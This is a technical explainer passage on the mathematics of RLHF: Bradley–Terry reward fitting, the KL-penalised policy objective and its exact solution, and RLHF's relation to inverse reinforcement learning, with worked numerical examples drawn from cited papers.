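# RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning and offline policy optimisation

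## How does RLHF work, and how is it written as mathematics?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good output but people can tell a better one from a worse one, as with helpful answers or readable summaries. Raters compare outputs, usually two at a time. Developers use those comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives each output a score, and then train the system to produce outputs with high scores. RLHF developed from preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). Christiano and colleagues used RLHF in 2017 to train agents on Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and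 in 2022 OpenAI named it as the method used to train ChatGPT.

Theorists analyse fitting the reward model as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from the choices it supposedly explains. They analyse the training that follows as policy optimisation from limited data. Both analyses start from the same few formulas.

### The pipeline

RLHF starts with a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the limits of pretraining by comparing how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about state governors, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu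 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other later training, answers in two sentences and stops.

The prompt, $x$, is the text given to the model, and the response, $y$, is the complete text it returns. The model generates text by random sampling, so for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which researchers call the policy. A reward $r(x, y)$ is a single number for how good $y$ is as a response to $x$.

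Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern that most later accounts follow. They worked at OpenAI with about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, in what follows.
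2. **Reward modelling.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model responses. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team took a fine-tuned model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict which response of each pair the contractors had preferred.
3. **Policy training.** On another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all, the model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model towards higher scores.

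The second step exists largely because comparing responses is easier than writing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. When asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second response, and that choice completes one data point.

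The procedure worked well as measured by human preference, which it was built to improve. Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training recipes have since grown. Lambert describes the 2024 recipe Tülu 3 as supervised training on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and merge them at the end. RLHF is now one stage among several, though its mathematics has changed little.

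### From comparisons to a reward

Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of such choices has to be probabilistic, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

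Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each response's chance of winning is therefore proportional to $e$ raised to the power of its reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and as the gap between the rewards grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

If a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, then B beats A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, C beats B with the same probability, and C beats A with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. So about one rater in eight picks A over C, which the model treats as noise in the choice. The assumption that people's errors follow this curve is disputed.

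Fitting the reward model means running the formula backwards. Write $y_w$ for the response that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The developer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose B. The summed log-likelihood is largest when B's reward exceeds A's by the log of the odds, $\log(73/27) \approx 0.99$, which is close to the true gap of 1. Each choice shifts the fitted rewards in proportion to how badly the current rewards predicted it. At the true rewards, a vote for C over A has a loss (negative log-likelihood) of 0.13, compared with 2.13 for a vote for A over C.

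Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The features come from inside the language model, and there are 4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B. The likelihood assumes that the comparisons are independent, but pairs from one ranking are not, because they share the same responses and the same rater. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in one batch solved the problem.

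Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would predict the same choices as 0, 1 and 2, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

### The training objective and its solution

Training a policy only to maximise its average reward causes two problems. The first is that the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single best response, so in the example it would always return C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even a perfect reward function would produce this collapse, and a language model that can say only one thing is rarely what anybody wants. The second problem is errors in the reward. The reward model has learned from responses that resemble the reference policy's, and its scores become less reliable as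 the trained policy moves away from them.

The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The weight $\beta$ sets the price. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the same objective also describes training on checkable answers, with a correctness test supplying $r$ in place of a model of human preference.

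Unusually for reinforcement learning, this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, takes a few lines. Write the reward as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, so that it can join the logarithm inside the KL term, then multiply and divide by $Z(x)$. The objective turns into

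$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

In the example, let the reference policy give A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Reference × e^reward | Optimal probability |
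|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z \approx 2.79$, and dividing each of its entries by $Z$ gives the last column. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, for a total of 1.03. The unchanged reference policy scores 0.70. Always returning C gets the full reward of 2 but has a penalty of 1.61, so its total of 0.39 is worse than with no training. The optimal policy depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ its probabilities are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, while at $\beta = 2$ they are nearly equal, at 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35.

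The optimal policy depends on the reference policy as well as the raters' preferences. Raters prefer C to A by odds of about 7.4 to 1, but the optimal policy returns C only about 3 times as often as A, because the reference policy was 2.5 times as likely to return A as C.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame, since maximising reward without the penalty degrades the model, while other methods that minimise a divergence work about as well without any reinforcement learning. The algebra is the same under either name, but their reading separates two ways to fail, since the target distribution can be wrong or training can miss it. It explains less about the path training takes, and they concede that it does not explain why, in experiments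 by Bai and colleagues, average reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

Training may miss the target, because nobody can compute $\pi^*$ for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and $Z(x)$ sums over all of them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even estimating $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation. PPO and similar algorithms avoid the sum by sampling responses from the current policy. They give each response the score $r(x,y) - \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ and make the high-scoring ones more likely.

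### One action or many?

So far each response has counted as a single choice. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. The policy receives a prompt, chooses one "arm" (a whole response) and gets a reward, which ends the episode. But a language model produces its response one token at a time, and the second standard formalisation treats each token as a separate choice.

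That formalisation is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of sequential decisions in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, illustrate it with the prompt "The color of the sky", which is the first state. The policy picks the token "is", and the next state is "The color of the sky is". It then picks "blue", and continues until it picks a special token that ends the response. The transition rule appends the chosen token to the text, so it is deterministic and known in advance, whereas a robot has to learn by trial how its surroundings react. Only the reward is not supplied, so Sun and van der Schaar write the problem as MDP\R, a decision process without its reward function.

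For a single prompt and response, the two descriptions are largely equivalent. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio in the KL penalty is a sum over tokens. Appending a token is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling. If the reward arrives with the last token and is undiscounted, the per-token rewards and penalties add up to the score that the bandit version gives the whole response, so both versions have the same optimal policy.

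Practitioners mix the two formulations. Ouyang and colleagues describe their setting as a bandit but apply the KL penalty at each token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls it a contradiction that standard RLHF learns its reward for whole responses and then optimises per token. The contradiction doesn't change the optimum, but it does affect the algorithm. PPO trains a second network to predict, after each token, how much reward is still to come, and uses those predictions to assign credit within the response.

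Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether this machinery helps. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, reward fell steadily as they made PPO rely more on its predictions. Across their models and datasets, plain policy-gradient training beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, and treating the whole response as one action did not reduce performance. They attribute this to starting from a fine-tuned model, which already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the noise that PPO's predictions are meant to suppress is small. Their tests covered dialogue and summarisation, which are among the tasks that best suit the bandit view.

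The bandit view gives each response a single score, so the fitted reward model cannot spread credit over individual steps. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that work in games and robotics usually assumes a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, which lets the fitted model credit the steps that recur in preferred behaviour. The equivalence also fails once something other than the model writes part of the text. If a user replies, or a program returns an error, the next state is no longer a known function of the last token. Lambert expects discounting, which RLHF has mostly not used, to become relevant again for agents that call tools, run code and browse the web.

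In the example, the rewards were given. A real developer has only a finite list of raters' choices between responses that some earlier model happened to produce. Researchers who study RLHF formally ask two questions about that list. The first is whether even unlimited votes among A, B and C would establish the rewards 0, 1 and 2, or only something weaker. The second is how good a policy the developer can learn from the list, for example how close training can come to the probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 if the raters hardly ever saw C.

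## In what sense is training a reward model inverse reinforcement learning?

In 1998 Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward from behaviour, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it. They assumed that an expert always acts optimally and asked which reward functions would make the expert's policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that favours rewards under which the expert's policy does much better than the alternatives.

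*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on learned rewards, raises a more practical problem with IRL, which assumes that people pursue their reward directly even when that is an inefficient way to communicate it. Someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so in one sentence, but they would have to make coffee at eight several days in a row to demonstrate it.

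Comparisons avoid that inefficiency, but they don't record anybody pursuing a goal, so fitting a reward model to them isn't obviously IRL. The argument that it is depends on a model of human choice that entered IRL in 2008.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Real experts make mistakes, and a method that assumes optimal behaviour cannot explain them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that experts usually take good trajectories and sometimes take worse ones. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, which for a language model means a whole response. They described trajectories by their features and looked for a probability distribution over trajectories whose average features match the expert's. Many distributions do, so they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. If every action has a predictable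 effect, that distribution is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory, a weighted sum of its features. Each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. An expert writer who follows the maximum-entropy IRL model produces them with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective gives the same probabilities if $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform. Maximum-entropy IRL therefore models the expert as someone who has already solved RLHF's optimisation problem with a uniform reference policy.

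The analyst fits the weights by maximum likelihood, raising the weight on features that are more common in the demonstrations than in the model's predictions and lowering the others until the two match. The denominator is hard to compute because it sums over all trajectories, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this sum by calculating the expected number of visits to each state under the model. That works when there are few enough states to list, but in text generation every possible beginning of a text is a state, and there are too many of those to list.

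### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put demonstrations and comparisons into one statistical framework. They used a model of choice associated with the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in which a person who faces a set of options $S$ picks option $y$ with probability

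$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{r(y')}}$$

This is maximum-entropy IRL when the choice set $S$ contains every possible trajectory, and the Bradley–Terry model when $S$ contains two responses. In both cases, the data are choices, each with the set it came from, and the analyst looks for the reward that makes those choices most probable.

Luce's model has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The expert writer produces C about 7.4 times as often as A, whether or not B is available. If the writer can choose only between C and A, the probability of C is therefore $0.67/(0.67 + 0.09) \approx 0.88$, the same probability that the Bradley–Terry model gave for a rater preferring C to A.

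Rankings lie between these cases. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of the whole set, then the best of what remains. The ranking C, B, A has probability $0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$. Zhu and colleagues proved that splitting rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, still converges to the right reward, but that fitting the full ranking makes better use of large samples. Their simulations showed the same advantage, which was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

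*Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) makes explicit one more assumption needed to link writing and judging. It models a person who chooses among all trajectories but whose habits make some likelier than others before reward enters. Restricting that person to two options gives the Bradley–Terry model only if the habits are uniform. Suppose the writer has the habits of the reference policy in the example, which favoured A over C by 2.5 to 1. The writer then produces C only about three times as often as A, and an analyst who ignored the habits would infer a reward gap of about 1.1 when the true gap is 2. People's writing surely reflects habit as well as preference. A rater who sees both responses has less need to rely on habit, which is one reason to expect the two kinds of data to disagree in practice even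 where the formula is the same.

### How much data does each kind need?

Zhu and colleagues also worked out how fast the estimates improve. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with weights $\theta$, and fitted the weights to $n$ comparisons. Leaving out a regularisation term that covers directions the data never test, their result is that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

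$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gaps over the pairs in the data, and $C$ is a constant. The number $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the permitted size of the rewards grows, because choices that nearly always go the same way carry little information about the size of the gap. Otherwise the bound behaves as in ordinary regression, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

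Their bound for maximum-entropy IRL has the same form, but with a different $\gamma$ and an extra factor of $M$, the largest number of trajectories that can follow any starting state. Guaranteeing the same error would take $M^2$ times as much data. For responses of 100 tokens, $M$ is about $10^{500}$, so the bound guarantees nothing at any conceivable sample size.

The factor is probably too pessimistic, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that breaking each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve it. The demonstration bound also limits the error over all pairs of possible trajectories, while the comparison bound limits it only over the pairs that raters saw.

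In the example, a demonstration of C or A gives exactly as much information about the gap between them as one comparison of the two, by the independence property, and a demonstration of B gives none. The writer produces C or A 76% of the time, so on average about 1.3 demonstrations give as much information as one comparison, whereas the bound's factor of $M^2$ would be 9. But demonstrations are a poor way to settle a question about a particular pair of text responses, because any given pair makes up a tiny share of what a writer might produce. Unless other demonstrations share the relevant features, an experimenter who wants to know about that pair should ask for a comparison of the two.

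An accurate reward in this sense doesn't guarantee a good policy, for which Zhu and colleagues need a further device, pessimism.

### Other kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the shared model well beyond demonstrations and comparisons. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of things the person could have done. Each option $c$ stands for one or more trajectories, and a "grounding function" $\psi$ records which. The person then chooses according to average reward:

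$$P(c \mid S) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[R(\tau)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in S} \exp\!\big(\kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c')}[R(\tau)]\big)}$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how reliably people pick the better option. This pattern of choice is called Boltzmann rationality, and the formulas above use $\kappa = 1$.

| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
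|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any possible trajectory | Itself |
| Comparison | Either of the two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Switching a robot off | Switching it off, or leaving it on | Stopping there, or the robot's planned trajectory |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Any push the person might have given | The planned trajectory, bent by that push |
| Spoken instruction | Any instruction the person might have given | The trajectories that satisfy it, all equally likely |

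Suppose a user of the example model can say either "anything but A" or "anything". The first instruction allows B and C, whose average reward is 1.5, and the second allows all three, whose average reward is 1. At $\kappa = 1$ the user gives the first instruction with probability $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, so hearing it is weak evidence that A is bad.

A developer can combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, since all of them depend on the same reward. However, somebody has to specify the set of options the person is choosing from, and the inferred reward depends on that set. The specification is unrealistic for demonstrations, because nobody who writes a 100-token answer weighs it against $10^{500}$ others. It is nearly accurate for comparisons, where the person chooses between the two responses on the screen.

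### Does the label fit?

Sun and van der Schaar class RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it infers people's objectives from feedback. They class direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, as IRL for the same reason. But in their survey's table of problem settings, IRL learns from a dataset of behaviour and "preference-based RL" learns from a dataset of preferences, and RLHF and DPO are listed only under the second heading. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reverses the hierarchy, treating IRL as the approach to reward modelling that uses trajectories as feedback.

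In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) rejects the description of RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning. He calls it a "two-stage forward problem", in which the analyst learns a reward from people's judgements and then solves the decision problem that the reward defines, rather than trying to rationalise observed behaviour. Yet in the same chapter he traces a line of descent from Daniel McFadden's logit model of consumer choice (1974), through John Rust's models of choice over time, to maximum-entropy IRL and then DPO. He also warns that comparisons only partly determine the reward, which is the characteristic difficulty of an inverse problem.

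Much of this disagreement is about words. A rater's click is behaviour, and fitting a reward to many clicks means inferring a cause from its effects. Rawat describes two forward stages, but the first still contains this inference. He is right that the data come from a different activity and serve a different purpose, and these differences have consequences that the shared formula doesn't show.

Raters judge responses rather than write them. A demonstration reflects both what a person wants and what they can do, so a poor chess player's games are bad evidence about whether they want to win. Judgements depend much less on the person's own ability, since people can recognise a good proof or joke that they could not have written. But raters can also favour a response because it looks right, even when it is wrong. Modelling both demonstrations and judgements as noisy reward maximisation uses the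 same equation for two quite different sources of noise.

Fitting a reward to judgments is also computationally far easier than fitting one to demonstrations. To test a candidate reward against demonstrations, the analyst has to work out how an expert with that reward would behave, which means solving a reinforcement learning problem at every step of the fitting. A comparison requires only the rewards that the candidate assigns to the two responses. Developers can therefore train a reward model as an ordinary classifier before any policy training begins.

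In classical IRL, the expert's options come from the environment. In RLHF the experimenter chooses them, which can make the reward easier to infer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites a result by Amin and colleagues (2017) that a fully rational person's reward can be recovered if the learning system can design the sequence of tasks the person faces. But raters give no feedback on kinds of response that the experimenter never shows them.

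The final policy also has a different purpose in the two fields. An IRL system that has learned from an expert should behave like the expert. RLHF developers don't want a model that resembles its raters, and they choose the KL weight $\beta$ to get the behaviour they want. In the example, the trained policy returns C with probability 0.53 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.80 at $\beta = 0.5$, and neither figure is an estimate of how likely any person would be to return C.

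The IRL label is accurate for fitting the reward model. It is also useful because it lets us apply what IRL researchers know about rewards that data cannot determine and about people whose choices don't match the model's assumptions. The label is much less accurate for the policy training that follows.

### Supervised fine-tuning as imitation

RLHF does use demonstrations, in the supervised fine-tuning that comes before the reward model. Robotics researchers call this method behaviour cloning. It trains the policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation, without using a reward.

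Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the expert's next token at every position, minimises the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over complete responses to the model's. This direction of the divergence heavily penalises giving almost no probability to something the expert wrote, but only lightly penalises giving some probability to things the expert would never write. A model that cannot copy the expert exactly will therefore spread its probability too widely. Sun concludes that supervised fine-tuning suits closed tasks better than open-ended ones.

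The standard theoretical objection to behaviour cloning is that errors compound. The policy learns only from situations the expert encountered, so a mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) analysed this for tasks of $T$ steps. As Sun and van der Schaar present the result, a cloned policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's situations can make up to about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes. If the expert also labels the situations the learner encounters, the figure falls to about $T\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two figures are about 10 and 0.1 mistakes.

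*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites this bound as a reason to expect IRL to beat supervised fine-tuning on language models. There is reason to doubt this, because the bound counts every departure from the expert's action as a mistake, and at most points in a sentence many next words are acceptable. The bound also describes the worst case, in which one mistake leads to many more. That can happen in driving, where a car that drifts off the road may be stuck there, but a writer who chooses an odd word can usually still finish the paragraph well enough.

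Sun's equivalence gives another reason why the $T^2$ bound is not good evidence of how much response length matters. Fine-tuning minimises a divergence over whole responses, and keeping that divergence small prevents errors from compounding. By Pinsker's inequality, if the whole-response divergence is 0.02, the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most 0.1 between the expert's responses and the model's, however many tokens they contain. Length still matters because the divergence adds up over tokens, which makes it harder to keep small in long responses.

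It is also unclear whether the better bound applies to text. The $T\epsilon$ result needs an expert to say what should have come next in the learner's own text, and a fixed dataset contains no such corrections. Sun argues that training a language model on a fixed dataset still counts as an online problem, because we can sample the model's own text and see where it leads. IRL replaces the expert with a learned reward that scores whatever the model writes, and the benefit depends on how good that reward is.

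### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Zeng and colleagues built such a system for language models. They look for a reward whose optimal policy, under the usual KL penalty, gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Following the gradient of this objective raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the model's own responses. In practice, they train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, counting each demonstration as the winner over a response from the current model. They then train the policy on that reward and repeat both steps.

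One experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise online posts, using 10,000 demonstrations written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. With a GPT-4 model as judge, supervised fine-tuning alone won 24% of comparisons against the larger model, and the IRL method raised this to 33%. The result depends on human preferences more than the paper's subtitle, "Alignment Without Explicit Human Preferences", suggests, because the larger model had gone through RLHF and so raters' preferences had shaped the demonstrations.

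A second experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on dialogues. Two rounds of the method raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation marked out of 10, from 5.37 to 6.60. The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Safety accuracy probably fell because the reward model had learned to tell the dataset's responses from the Mistral model's own, a distinction that has little to do with safety.

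Zeng and colleagues compared their method with SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which also treats demonstrations as preferred to the model's own responses but has no separate reward model. SPIN defines a response's reward as the log of the ratio between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the previous policy. SPIN's first round raised the MT-Bench score to 6.16, but its second lowered it to 3.29.

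A short calculation suggests that part of this machinery does less than it appears to. Replace SPIN's logistic loss with a linear one, and the objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}[\log \pi(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}[\log \pi(y' \mid x)]$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning, and the second lowers the probability of the model's own responses. When the policy being trained is the one that generated those responses, the expected gradient of the second term is zero, because probabilities must add up to 1 and lowering each response's probability in proportion to how often it occurs changes nothing on average. If the developer draws fresh responses from the current policy at every step, linear SPIN equals supervised fine-tuning in expectation, with some extra noise. The logistic version also follows the fine-tuning gradient on average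 at the start of each round, because every pair has a margin of zero and so gets equal weight. It departs from fine-tuning only as the policy moves away from the one that generated the responses.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for IRL itself. If the reward for each response can be set independently, the reward that best explains the demonstrations has an optimal policy that reproduces their observed frequencies, which is also the goal of supervised fine-tuning. Any advantage of IRL must therefore come from restrictions on the reward, such as using a network that generalises from the responses in its training data to new ones. The gains Zeng and colleagues report are consistent with this, though the extra rounds of training may also have contributed.

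### Combining both kinds of data

If demonstrations and comparisons are choices governed by one reward, a developer can fit that reward to both at once. Li and colleagues do this by maximising

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r$ and $\alpha$ sets the weight on demonstrations. With $\alpha = 0$ the reward no longer depends on any policy, and the problem separates into the two familiar stages of RLHF.

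They argue that the standard pipeline combines the evidence badly, and illustrate this with two equally good responses. The 100 demonstrations split evenly, and ten comparisons happen to split 6 to 4. Pooling all 110 choices gives the first response a probability of $56/110 \approx 0.51$. RLHF with $\beta = 1$ gives it 0.6, because it multiplies the fine-tuned policy by the exponentiated reward without accounting for how few comparisons the reward is based on. The multiplication also counts agreement twice. If demonstrations and comparisons both give the first response a probability of 0.6, RLHF gives it 0.69.

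Li and colleagues judge a policy by how closely it matches the frequencies of people's choices, which is the standard for IRL. RLHF is meant to push the policy beyond those frequencies towards the better response, so 0.69 is a mistake only if the aim was to describe people's choices. For either purpose, they are right that a reward fitted to ten comparisons should not carry the same weight as one fitted to ten thousand.

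In experiments on three simulated robots, with 10,000 demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons, the joint method clearly outperformed RLHF. The design favoured the joint method because the demonstrations were of high quality while the comparisons covered only low- and medium-quality behaviour, so the RLHF reward model was not trained on any expert behaviour. The joint method also did better with language models of up to 1 billion parameters and stayed closer to the starting policy. In the language-model experiments, however, the same existing reward model was used to select the 10,000 demonstrations and to score the results. A method that draws more on the demonstrations would therefore tend to score well whether or not people liked its responses better.

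### Recovering rewards from trained models

Researchers can also apply IRL to the language model itself, treating it as the expert, to infer what its training rewarded. They might do this, for instance, when a developer has released a model without its reward model.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a two-step recipe that suits the task: estimate the expert's policy by behaviour cloning, then calculate a reward that would produce it. Many rewards would, so they add a rule that selects one. With a language model the first step is unnecessary for anyone who can read off the model's probabilities. The second is simple if the model has reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives

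$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, training moved the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The log-ratios of the new probabilities to the old are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus a constant 1.03.

Joselowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used IRL to extract reward models from the outputs of small language models that had been trained with RLHF to be less toxic. The best of these reward models predicted human preferences with more than 80% accuracy. Training new models on the extracted rewards reduced toxicity about as well as the original training had. Toxicity is a favourable test because the researchers knew what the training had targeted and could check the answer, which an investigator who doesn't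 know the target can't do.

The calculation also needs the reference policy. Someone who has only the finished model in the example can take the logs of its probabilities, but the gaps between those logs are 0.49 and 0.59, while the true gaps are both 1. The recovered numbers combine what the raters rewarded with what was already likely under the reference policy. If training stopped short of the optimum, as it generally does, even the full formula describes the policy the developers ended up with, which may differ from the optimal policy for their reward.

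## How much of a reward function can comparisons reveal?

A property of the reward is identifiable if unlimited votes from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly would determine it. For the responses A, B and C, the gaps between the rewards are identifiable, but the rewards themselves (0, 1 and 2) are not, because adding the same number to all three leaves the vote probabilities unchanged.

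### A separate constant for each prompt

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy either. It multiplies each term $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and their sum $Z(x)$ by $e^{10/\beta}$. This factor cancels, which DPO relies on, so the probabilities stay at 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

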